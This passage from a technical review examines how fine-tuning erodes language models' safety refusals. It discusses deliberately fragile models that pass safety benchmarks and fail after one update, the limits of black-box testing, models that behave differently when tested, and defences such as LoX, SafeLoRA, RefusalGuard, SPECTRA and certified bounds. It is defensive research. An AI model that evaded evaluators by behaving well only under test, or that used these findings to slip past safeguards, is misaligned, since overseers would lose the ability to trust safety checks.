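Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile and ordinary models also did not behave identically. Bakman and colleagues accept that a sufficiently comprehensive test might tell them apart, but reply that whoever builds such a model can make it behave well on any fixed benchmark. This reply is convincing for public benchmarks but less so for requests that the hospital writes itself and keeps private. Still, the fragile models passed AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests that had played no part in building them, so testing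 with new requests does not guarantee detection.

### The demand for safety at every step size

Robust alignment requires a model to stay safe after a step of *any* size, which is a lot to ask. Even the balanced two-weight network fails if outputs above 10 are forbidden, because a step of size 2.2 takes its output to 10.24. By the formal definition neither network is robust, and they differ only once someone fixes the step size. (In wider networks, two versions can differ even under the full definition, because rescaling can change the direction in which an output moves.)

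Something similar happened to an ordinary language model, the unmodified Mistral-7B. Its harm score on AdvBench rose from 1.6 to 4.2 after one training step on Dolly at the largest step size tested, 0.001. The researchers describe the model's behaviour at that step size as degenerate, so some of the increase may reflect broken text. Either way, nobody would deploy a model in that state, and a definition that counts its failure as a safety problem is stricter than a hospital needs.

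Bakman and colleagues reply that a large step may make a model less useful but shouldn't teach it to do things it previously avoided. That is a reasonable hope for moderate steps, but an enormous step can move the weights almost anywhere.

The proof gives a better answer, because it works for any single step size fixed in advance. Even if the hospital promised to always use 0.0001, there would still be a network that passed every test and failed after a step of that size. A fragile model also doesn't have to be tuned to one exact step size. One built for steps of 0.0001 scored below 0.09 on AdvBench at all ten sizes tested between 0.0001 and 0.001.

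### Whether ordinary training produces such networks

The theorem shows that fragile networks exist, but not how common they are in practice. Bakman and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary training commonly produces them. They suggest that milder forms, such as failure after many harmless updates, may occur naturally.

Research on how networks train gives some reason to think that very lopsided weights are rare. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that when a common class of networks is trained with infinitely small steps, the difference between the squared sizes of the weights entering and leaving each neuron never changes. Networks usually start with small random weights, so this difference starts and stays small.

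Real training uses random batches of data, which can balance the weights further. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) analysed the same two-weight network in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Training without noise preserves any imbalance between the weights, but the noise from random batches shrinks it towards zero, as does weight decay (a common penalty on large weights). Such training would gradually move the lopsided network towards the balanced one.

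It is less clear how far this carries over to chat models. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extended the conservation laws to the paired matrices in Transformers and showed that these laws hold approximately for ordinary gradient descent with small steps. The paper generally found no such law for a simplified version of Adam, the family of methods that includes AdamW.

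*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) checked eight public models and found that their matrix pairs were already close to balance. Equalising the sizes within each pair would take scaling factors between 0.84 and 1.08, whereas the lopsided network in the example would need a factor of 10. This is good evidence against crude imbalance in ordinary models, but it doesn't rule out every fragile network, because one factor per pair can miss a matrix A that stretches only a few directions.

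People also rescale weights on purpose. Kim points out that some compression methods do so before storing the weights at lower precision, and *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) uses such rescaling to speed up training. Neither use is malicious, but a model's weights may have been through several such edits by the time a hospital downloads it. Good test results are therefore better evidence of future behaviour when the model's history is well documented than when the model is an anonymous upload, though they are not proof in either case.

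*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument that black-box evaluation can't in general distinguish a truly aligned model from one that behaves differently when it detects a test. It also argues that behavioural tests are still informative. They support a claim about how the model behaves under the tested conditions.

### Evidence that the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem applies only to evidence from the model's outputs before the update. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to use the weights, the update rule or the behaviour of the updated model.

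Anyone with access to the weights can distinguish the two networks in the example by summing the squares of each network's weights. For a real model, the hospital could calculate the gradient on its planned training data and check where the first step would lead. Such networks can also be distinguished by a certificate that covers a region of weights, because the same change in weights changes their outputs by different amounts.

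Gradients depend on how a network's weights are arranged, not only on what the network computes, so a gradient-based score is a poor guide to the computation. Kim shows that rescaling can make such a score arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. In one experiment, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions until a gradient-based rule deleted 22 of their attention heads. The rule chose partly different heads in each version, and their accuracies ended up at 94.84 and 50.92 percent. But the effect of an update also depends on how the weights are arranged, so the gradient overlaps and Fisher matrices used to explain alignment drift can contain information that no black-box test could supply. They have to be measured on the same arrangement of weights that the hospital will fine-tune.

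Changing the update rule can also help. If the hospital first rescaled the lopsided network's weights from 10 and 0.1 to 1 and 1, the training step would give 1.21, as it does for the balanced network. Kim proves that balancing the matrix pairs, along with the running averages that AdamW stores, makes rescaled copies of a Transformer train identically from then on. This prevents a difference in scaling, which tests before the update can't detect, from causing bad behaviour after it, but the copies could still all become unsafe.

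LoRA alone doesn't stop lopsided weights from magnifying an update. If the hospital froze the larger weight in the lopsided network and trained only a correction to the smaller one, the output would still jump to 11, compared with 1.1 for the balanced network. LoRA's own thin matrices can also be balanced or lopsided, since many different pairs have the same product. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) proposes a training method that makes the same change to the model whichever pair represents the adapter. This makes the adapter's training more predictable, but it doesn't rebalance the frozen weights.

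The simplest remedy is to test the model after the update, though testing a sample of requests still has its usual limits. The hospital could also fine-tune and test a copy before committing to the update. This trial should use the real data and settings. The fragile Llama model scored 0.923 for safety after fine-tuning on maths problems but 0.085 after training on general instructions, so a trial with the maths problems would not have predicted the second score.

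Testing after the update works only if there is a finished version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and then deploying it. A model that keeps learning from its users is never frozen. Every test of such a model comes before another update, so the theorem limits what any of these tests can guarantee.

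## Training methods that try to preserve safety behaviour

Testing after an update can show the hospital that its model has stopped refusing some requests, but it doesn't prevent the loss. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty proposed ways to prevent or repair it. Some strengthen the model before release, while others change the training data, restrict the update or repair the finished model. Several sharply reduce harmful answers and barely affect performance on the new task. Their results vary a lot between models, though, and none comes with a proof that covers the hospital's next update.

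### Strengthening refusals before release

A developer can do more safety training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-2-7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety examples, then fine-tuned each version on school maths. The version with the fewest safety examples then answered 33 percent of 100 harmful requests, and the version with the most answered 15 percent. Another comparison in the same paper gives 47 and 11 percent for the same two amounts. Both show a clear benefit but differ on its size. The approach helped less in Guo and colleagues' tests, where a Llama model lost most of its refusals despite about 10,000 extra safety examples.

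LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens the effect of safety training without any further training. It has three steps.

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the safety-trained weights. For each weight matrix, this gives the change D that safety training made.
2. Split D into a sum of simple matrices, ordered from largest to smallest, and keep the first k. Perin and colleagues choose the smallest k that gives the pretrained model nearly all the refusals of the safety-trained one. For their main Llama model, k was only 6.
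3. Add these k pieces a second time, multiplied by a factor c:

new weights = pretrained weights + D + c × (the k largest pieces of D)

With c = 1.25, the six largest pieces become 2.25 times as large, and the rest of D stays the same. Later fine-tuning then has to make a larger change to cancel those six pieces.

Perin and colleagues compared LoX with SafeInst, an older defence that mixes a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table shows harmful-response rates after fine-tuning, in percent.

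| Later training data | No defence | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Openly harmful examples | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX had little effect on performance on the new tasks. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 37.1 percent without a defence to 36.5 percent with LoX, and helpfulness after training on Dolly rose slightly.

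The results above are for the model on which LoX worked best. For the Llama version with only 22,500 safety examples, LoX lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 69 to 56 percent, but raised it from 69 to 81 percent on one dataset designed to remove refusals. For two Mistral models, the improvement after Alpaca was three percentage points. One of them also wrote nonsense when the factor was too high, so the researchers reduced the factor to 0.5.

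Perin and colleagues explain the good results with a map of the harmful-response rate around the model in weight space. LoX seems to move the model from a narrow safe region to a wide, flat one. But the map covers only two of the billions of directions in which the model can move, so an unsafe region could still be close by in another direction.

### Choosing the fine-tuning data

The hospital can't control the developer's safety training, but it can use SafeInst, a simple defence that adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data. In the experiments on harmless data, these examples made up 2.5 percent of the total, which would be about 200 in a set of 8,000 consultations. SafeInst did at least as well as LoX on all three harmless datasets, and maths accuracy fell by less than a point. It failed on openly harmful data, where there were only three safety examples and about a hundred harmful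 ones.

This is one of the more encouraging results in the field for benign fine-tuning. It comes from only 100 test requests, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. The requests were also blunt, and training on a few hundred refusals of blunt requests may not teach a model to keep refusing requests that look like ordinary questions from a patient's relative.

A more elaborate approach is to choose which task examples to train on. *SAFE-DRIFT* starts by asking what the best small update would be. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss, Δθ the change in the weights, and F the Fisher matrix, calculated on a set of reference prompts whose answers should stay the same. The method looks for the update that

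maximises −g · Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The first quantity is the expected improvement on the task. The limit ρ is a budget for how much the reference answers may change, and ε keeps the update small enough for the approximations to work. When both limits matter, the best update points along

−(F + aI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and a is a positive number that depends on the budget. Suppose the task gradient is equally strong in two directions, one with an eigenvalue of 99 and one with an eigenvalue of zero. If a is 1, the update moves a hundred times further in the second direction, where the reference answers don't react. The method then picks training examples one at a time so that their combined gradients come close to this ideal update, and ordinary fine-tuning follows on the chosen examples.

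In its medical experiment, *SAFE-DRIFT* selected a quarter of 2,000 exam questions as training data. Accuracy on a second medical exam rose by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 points for random choice and three other selection methods. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 3.8 points instead of 6.2 to 8.3. The trade-off between task performance and side effects was better on programming data, and *SAFE-DRIFT* did better on both than the simpler approach of mixing reference examples into the training data.

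The predicted change in the reference answers also ranked the medical runs almost exactly as the measured change did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, though the correlation was 0.67 in another experiment. The Fisher matrix therefore seems useful for comparing updates of this size. But none of the main experiments measured refusals, and the method protects only what the reference prompts cover. If the hospital's prompts cover weapons and poisons but not dosing, the budget doesn't limit changes to dosing advice.

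### Restricting the update

SafeLoRA edits the LoRA update after training, without changing the data. Like LoX, it uses the difference in weights between a model with safety training and one without. For each layer, it projects the update BA onto the directions of that difference, and replaces the update with the projection only if the two are very different. The idea is that an update confined to these directions is less likely to undo the safety training.

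In June 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four tasks. The researchers saved 20 versions for each combination of model and task. For SafeLoRA, they reported the safest version and the most accurate one. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful-response rate, both in percent.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest version | SafeLoRA, most accurate version |
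|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

SafeLoRA usually reduced the Llama models' capability. SafeLoRA's safest version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA in all eight combinations of Llama model and task, and even its most accurate version was less accurate than ordinary LoRA in seven. The loss could be tiny, as in the first row, where the most accurate version lost less than a point of accuracy and more than halved the harmful answers.

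In the last row, SafeLoRA made Qwen3-8B both less accurate and less safe on science questions. The difference for the safest version, 6.6 against 5.7 percent, could easily be chance, but the rise to 9.7 percent is too large for that. The comparison even favoured SafeLoRA, because the researchers picked its safest version using the safety results but picked the ordinary version for accuracy alone.

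Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, restrict changes to the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They keep all the original weights fixed and train small modules that edit this state in some layers. Beforehand, they find the few directions in which the internal state differs when the model refuses. Let h be the state before an edit, h′ the state after it, and P the projection onto those refusal directions. Training then minimises

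task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Training adds a penalty, scaled by the coefficient λ, for edits along the refusal directions. The penalty grows with the size of the edit and is zero for edits at right angles to those directions.

In an experiment close to the hospital's case, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with no harmful content. With ordinary LoRA, the model scored 79.2 percent on the exam and answered between 33 and 38 percent of harmful requests on three benchmarks. With RefusalGuard, it scored 77.5 percent and answered between 4 and 5.2 percent. In a separate comparison, the harmful-response rate was 41 percent with the penalty turned off (λ = 0) and 12 percent at λ = 0.1, so the penalty accounted for most of the reduction.

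The formula still has two gaps. It averages over the new training data, so it penalises edits made while the model processes medical questions, not harmful requests. And an edit that leaves the refusal directions unchanged in one layer can still change them in later layers, which process the edited state. AlignGuard-LoRA (2025) applies a related penalty to weights instead, using the Fisher matrix to separate the part of a LoRA update that affects safety from the part that serves the task. Such penalties discourage movement in the protected directions but don't limit how far it can go.

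Freezing a layer prevents it from changing at all during training. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether freezing the layers that matter for refusals preserves refusals. They first removed a model's refusals by training it on harmful examples. Then they copied the original model's internal state into the damaged model, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals came back. In Llama-3.1-8B, this pointed to the first 18 of 32 layers. They froze those layers in a fresh copy of the model and repeated the harmful training.

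After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with some layers frozen, the model refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, compared with more than 92 percent originally. When the researchers repeated the copying test, refusals came back only at layer 27 or 28, instead of around layer 15, so the damage had moved into the unfrozen layers. Refusals also fell to almost nothing in the five other models tested. Freezing still had some effect, because a second judge rated the answers as less harmful than those given without it, and many included legal or ethical warnings.

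Although the damage here was deliberate and did not come from benign fine-tuning, the result still undermines the reasoning behind many of these defences. Lee and colleagues had correctly found a place in the model where restoring the original state restored refusals, but protecting it did not preserve them.

### Repairing the finished model

If the hospital has already fine-tuned its model, it can try to put the refusals back. The quickest method in Seth and colleagues' SafeTune library is task arithmetic:

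repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + c × (safer weights − original weights)

The safer weights come from giving the original model extra safety training. Combining the weights takes seconds because it needs only addition and subtraction. Model merging is closely related. For example, SafeMERGE blends the fine-tuned model with a safer one only in selected layers.

Seth and colleagues compared task arithmetic with two slower methods. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning and removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the finished model to make harmful answers less likely. The table gives average refusal rates, in percent, over seven benchmarks.

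| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Task arithmetic was enough when the damage was mild, and recovered much of the loss even in the worst case. The slower methods often left the model refusing more than the original did. This may be good, since every request in this average is harmful, but a model that refused everything would also score 100 percent. Tests also have to check capability. SafeGrad improved maths accuracy by 8.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning, whereas SCRUB reduced it to zero.

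Tests of general refusals can miss harms specific to a model's task, as the repaired credit-risk assistant shows. After the repair, it refused 93.5 percent of general harmful requests, slightly more than before any fine-tuning. But when prompts tried to draw it into unfair lending, 91.7 percent of its responses still justified a decision by a protected attribute, compared with 66.7 percent before fine-tuning.

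In November 2026, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, published SPECTRA, which edits a few weight matrices directly. They take the original model's average internal state on harmful prompts and subtract its average on harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction r. They then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and construct a projection Π that keeps the outputs of a matrix W that are most active on them. The edit is

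W′ = W + c r rᵀ Π W

When the original matrix would output h, the edited matrix outputs h + c(rᵀΠh)r. The push towards refusal is proportional to rᵀΠh. If rᵀΠh is 4 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a request for a recipe, the push is forty times stronger for the harmful request, so the model doesn't need a separate filter to tell them apart.

SPECTRA lowered the rate of harmful responses to requests for medically unsafe help from 28.8 to 11.6 percent in a medical Llama-2 model and from 20.0 to 5.4 percent in a medical Gemma 2 model. Neither model lost accuracy on two medical exams. SPECTRA had almost no effect on a financial Llama-2 model, whose harmful answers fell from 12 to 10 out of 142. The harmful-response rate fell the most in a financial Gemma 2 model, from 71.8 to 7.0 percent, but that model lost five points on a reading test.

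The edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.3 points or less in the two medical models, whereas SafeMERGE raised them by 11 and 14 points. But Chhabra and colleagues measured this with general instructions from Alpaca. A parent's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler may produce an internal state much more like that of a harmful request, and hospitals especially need models to answer such questions. Chhabra and colleagues also had to adjust the strength of the edit for each model.

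### Why good averages don't cover the next update

All the methods that protect particular directions depend on an estimate of those directions. LoX and SafeLoRA infer them from the difference between two models, which includes changes unrelated to refusal. RefusalGuard and SPECTRA infer them from samples of prompts. If the model refuses some harmful requests in a way the samples don't capture, the method may leave those refusals unprotected.

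Even an accurate estimate of the refusal directions can go out of date as training changes the model. RefusalGuard calculates these directions once and keeps them fixed. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri recalculated them after 1,000 steps and measured how far they had turned, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle. The directions still turned with RefusalGuard, but by 0.11 rather than the 0.31 measured with unrestricted training.

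SPECTRA gives more mixed evidence. The refusal direction calculated from the original model worked better after fine-tuning than one recalculated from the fine-tuned model, but the best layer at which to apply it had changed. On the medical Llama-2 model, applying the direction at the layer identified after fine-tuning reduced one automated attack's success rate from 31 to 4 percent, while applying it at the original layer reduced the rate only to 20 percent.

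Researchers also judge success on the updates they happened to try. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that deletes the two largest components of an update. It restored 99 percent of Llama's original refusals after three passes over the training data, but 35 percent after eight. Nobody had designed the longer training to defeat the repair, and a hospital might make the same change because its model hadn't yet learned the task. Seth and colleagues found a similar problem across models. Seven defences that act during training, including layer freezing, barely did better than no defence and didn't carry over from one model family to another.

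In 2024, Qi and colleagues re-evaluated defences meant to preserve open models' safeguards through later fine-tuning, and found that modest changes to the evaluation could make a defence look much more durable than it was. The methods have since improved, but the problem with the evidence remains. A test on five datasets supports claims about similar updates, but not about longer training or fine-tuning on next year's consultations.

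### The case for cheap, imperfect protection

Developers of these defences can fairly reply that most fine-tuning isn't an attack. The hospital wants to keep its model's refusals, so it has no reason to search for an update that bypasses its own protection. In the MedQA experiment, the harmful-response rate on one benchmark was 35 percent with ordinary LoRA and 4 percent with RefusalGuard. That reduction matters to the people who would otherwise have received harmful answers, whether or not anyone can prove it will last.

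Layer freezing also looks much better from this point of view. When Lee and colleagues made about 5 percent of the training data harmful, as might happen by accident, Llama with frozen layers learned its task and still refused between 74 and 92 percent of harmful requests. When they made 15 percent of the data harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 percent of those requests. The hospital's consultations might well include a few bad examples, although careless medical advice may not affect a model in the same way as the openly harmful examples in this experiment.

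The main danger is that people assume a protected model is safe and test it less. The other is over-refusal, which the hospital would have to measure on real patients' questions. Because the results are so uneven, a sensible hospital would probably start with the easiest step, mixing a few hundred safety examples into the consultations it trains on, and then run its safety tests anyway. If the model still refused fewer harmful requests than before, the hospital could try a repair that takes seconds and test again.

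## Bounds based on how far the weights move

A simple way to restrict an update is to limit how far the weights may move from the released model. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so if one weight changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest don't change, the model has moved 0.5. If safety could change only gradually with distance, a short enough move would be provably safe, and the hospital could check its own update by comparing two sets of weights. Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind. Some depend on a number that nobody knows for a real chat model. Others use only known numbers but cover much shorter distances than ordinary fine-tuning and apply only to a model with random noise in its weights.

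### A bound for training with safety examples mixed in

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove bounds for two common defences: mixing safety examples into the training data, as SafeInst does, and keeping the weights close to the original. With mixed data, training minimises

task loss + λ × loss on the safety examples

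where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hospital would need substitute safety examples, because developers rarely publish the originals. The theorem is about how well the updated model still does on the original data. The safety gap is the model's average loss on those data minus the lowest loss that any model could reach, so it is zero for a model that answers exactly as the developer intended. After training,

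safety gap ≤ 2C/λ + mismatch between the original and substitute data

where C is the largest size that the log-probability of an answer can have. The mismatch covers both the requests and the answers, and it would be zero if the hospital had the original data.

The term 2C/λ arises because the trained model has the lowest combined loss of all models, including one that fits the safety examples perfectly. If the trained model does worse than that model on the safety examples, it must make up for this on the task, where it can gain at most 2C. Dividing by λ gives the limit on how much worse it can do on the safety examples.

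This limit can be too loose to be useful. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of at least one in a hundred, C is about 460. With λ = 0.9, the highest value in the researchers' trade-off experiment, the limit 2C/λ is about 1,000. A model that gave every token of the intended answer a probability of one half would have a loss of about 69, so a limit of 1,000 rules out very little.

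The hospital couldn't calculate the mismatch without the developer's data. Wording also affects the mismatch, since "I can't help with that" and "I apologize, but no" count as different answers even if they are equally safe. The theorem also assumes training finds the exact minimum, which real training runs don't do.

A companion theorem limits how much the safety examples can hurt the new task. The limit is λ times the disagreement between the two datasets on identical inputs. The hospital's consultations and its safety examples would probably share no inputs, so the theorem implies that the safety examples would not hurt the new task at any λ. This conclusion assumes that the model can learn any combination of answers without one affecting another.

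### A bound for staying near the original weights

The other defence requires the updated weights to stay within a distance ε of the original ones. Chen, Shen and colleagues assume that within this distance the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of movement. It follows that

safety gap after fine-tuning ≤ L × ε + safety gap before

If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L of 5 and the weights move by 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.5. The proof takes one line because the conclusion nearly restates the assumption.

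The matching theorem about the new task contains a mistake. By its formula, the task loss falls by at least g²/(2L′), where g is the length of the task gradient and L′ limits how fast that gradient changes. One counterexample is a model with a single weight w, which starts at zero, and a task loss of ½(w − 1)². Both g and L′ are 1, so the loss should fall from 0.5 to zero. But if ε is 0.1, the weight can only reach 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.405. The formula needs the extra condition that ε is at least g/L′.

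To test the theorems, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, which stood in for the original safety data, and then fine-tuned it on other datasets. When they mixed in substitute examples from Alpaca, the safety gap was smaller with answers written by GPT-4, which had also written Orca's, than with answers from an older OpenAI model. Mixing in Orca itself made the gap smaller still. Performance on the new task suffered least when the model was fine-tuned on code edits, whose inputs have little in common with Orca's. Keeping the weights close to their starting values also preserved performance on Orca, but the model learned its new tasks less well than with mixed data.

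These results fit the theorems, but the experiments measured safety as low loss on answers from Orca, a general instruction dataset with tasks such as summarising and reasoning. The researchers didn't count refusals of harmful requests. The results are therefore better evidence about forgetting in general than about refusals, which Guo and colleagues found to be much more fragile than a recently learned science skill. The researchers also never estimated L, so they couldn't check whether L × ε was close to the real change or thousands of times larger.

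### Why the steepest slope is hard to find

For a certificate to be sound, L must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere within the permitted distance. Sampling many weight settings and taking the fastest change in safety measured at any of them can't guarantee this, because the result never exceeds the true maximum and may be too small.

The error can be very large. Suppose a model has one weight, and its safety loss is flat as the weight goes from 0 to 1, except that it rises by 1 between 0.500 and 0.501. The true L is 1,000, but measuring the slope at 20 random points would have a 98 percent chance of missing the rise and giving an estimate of zero.

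Having billions of weights makes this worse. If the loss rises along just one direction, with a slope of 1, a typical random direction in a space of 7 billion dimensions has a slope of about 0.000012. Computing the gradient avoids this problem at any single point by giving the steepest direction there, but the loss may be much steeper at another point within the permitted distance.

L also depends on how a network arranges its weights. The balanced and lopsided two-weight networks had identical outputs, but for an input of 1, the balanced network's output changes by up to 1.4 per unit of weight movement, and the lopsided network's by up to 10.

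Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these problems in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They retrain a model with about three billion weights to refuse more harmful requests, pulling the weights back towards their starting values at every step. If each training step has a limited size, this limits how far the weights move, and that distance times L limits the change in the harmful-response rate. They estimate neither the step limit nor L, and they state that the result isn't a safety certificate. They also point out that a model that always picks the most probable token can change its answer abruptly when two tokens swap places in the ranking. The slope can be infinite there.

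Even a correct L would permit only a very short distance, because L has to cover the most dangerous direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that models stay safe over much larger changes along the direction of their safety training than along harmful directions at right angles to it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) measures distance in a model's internal state instead of its weights and finds a similar problem. In one training run, the distance stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training moved the model further than harmful training did, so a distance limit tight enough to block the harmful training would also have blocked the harmless training.

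### Anchoring the parts that produce refusals

If overall distance is a poor guide, it may be better to limit only changes that affect refusals. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, try this with models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves. They use small extra networks to describe each layer's internal state as a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. The 1.2 to 1.8 percent of features that contribute most to refusing harmful requests form what they call the safety circuit. During training, a penalty called the anchor loss keeps the circuit's activity close to its activity in the original model.

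They prove that if the anchor loss is at most ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most C√ε. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. If two distributions have a KL divergence of ε, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.1.

The constant C again contains an unknown slope, here how sharply refusals respond to the circuit's activity. The anchor loss also comes from reference inputs, while the conclusion is about harmful requests, so the conclusion follows only if the reference inputs represent those requests well enough.

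The most important assumption is that refusals depend on the circuit. Liu, Fu and Ho describe this as verified by experiment, not as a premise of the theorem. But their proof uses it when it treats the probability of refusal as approximately a function of the circuit's activity. The accuracy of this approximation is unknown, so it can't support an exact bound.

The experiment gives mixed support. When Liu, Fu and Ho switched off the circuit in a small Llama model, its refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 96.2 to 48.7 percent. Changing equally many random features changed the rate by at most about 8 points. The circuit matters, but the model still refused almost half of the requests without it, so other parts of the network must contribute to refusals. Training could change those parts while the anchor loss stayed at zero.

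The method worked well as a defence. Fine-tuning without it cut the refusal rates of three small models from between 96 and 99 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. When the method was used, the rates stayed above 95 percent and the models improved at their tasks about as much. A Gemma model still refused 95.8 percent after 5,000 steps, ten times the usual length. However, the method also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Liu, Fu and Ho report only that the rate was below 18 percent at the penalty strength they recommend, and a hospital couldn't accept a rate close to that.

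*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves another conditional result, for reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. If an answer's safety is independent of its correctness, favouring correct answers leaves the safety score unchanged. For example, if 90 percent of all answers are safe and 90 percent of the correct ones are too, the score stays at 90 percent. The paper also gives a worst-case bound for when safety and correctness are not independent, provided that a penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original model's.

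Experiments are needed to show whether independence holds for a given model and task. The self-training runs in which refusals fell by about 25 points also used reinforcement learning. They are a good reason not to assume independence, though they don't refute the theorem, because the training apparently lacked that penalty.

### How random noise gives a known constant

Smoothing the score avoids the unknown slope. The smoothed score is the average score of the models produced by adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For example, it could be the average share of harmful requests that these noisy models refuse.

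If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d, the whole cloud moves by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds contain mostly the same models, so their average scores must be close, however abruptly scores change from one model to the next. This argument assumes nothing about the network except that its score lies between 0 and 1.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, apply this idea, called randomized smoothing, to fine-tuning. Earlier work had mostly added the noise to a model's inputs. Their simpler theorem limits the fall in the smoothed score to d/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 × d/σ. Their stronger one takes the starting score p into account:

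smoothed score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. If the weights move by σ, the guaranteed score is Φ(1.33), or about 0.91.

The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary divides weight space, with every model on one side refusing all harmful requests and every model on the other side answering them. If the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud, 99 percent of the cloud is on the safe side. Moving the cloud straight towards the boundary by σ leaves the centre 1.33σ away and 91 percent of the cloud on the safe side. The theorem shows that if 99 percent of the cloud starts out safe, no other arrangement of safe and unsafe models can leave a smaller share safe after a move of this size.

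| Distance moved | Guaranteed score from p = 0.99, simpler theorem | From p = 0.99, stronger theorem | From p = 0.999, stronger theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 79% | 97% | 99.5% |
| σ | 59% | 91% | 98% |
| 2σ | 19% | 63% | 86% |
| 3σ | none | 25% | 54% |

The hospital wants its model to answer at most 1 percent of harmful requests. If the smoothed score starts at 0.99, any movement of the weights lowers the guarantee below the required 99 percent. If the score starts at 0.999, the weights could move by about 0.76σ before that happened.

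Researchers had already used noise on weights to protect watermarks, which are simpler than refusals. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, trained image classifiers to give deliberately odd labels to a few special images, so that an owner could recognise a stolen copy. They also trained the networks to tolerate weight noise with σ = 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they certified that a network would still give at least 51 percent of the odd labels after its weights moved by a distance of 1. The noise training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3 to 86.0 percent.

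Fine-tuning such a network moved its weights by 2.85 in the first pass over the data at a small step size, and by 19.93 at a step size ten times larger. Both runs exceeded the certified distance well before the end of that pass, yet the smoothed network still gave all the odd labels after 50 passes. The bound is therefore cautious, since a model beyond the certified distance may still keep the trained behaviour, although there is no proof that it will.

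### Wide basins and a sharp cliff

The smoothed score is high only if the model tolerates noise. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) added random changes to chat models' weights and found what it called a safety basin, a region around the original weights in which a model stays safe. It proposed using the average safety across this region to predict the risk from fine-tuning.

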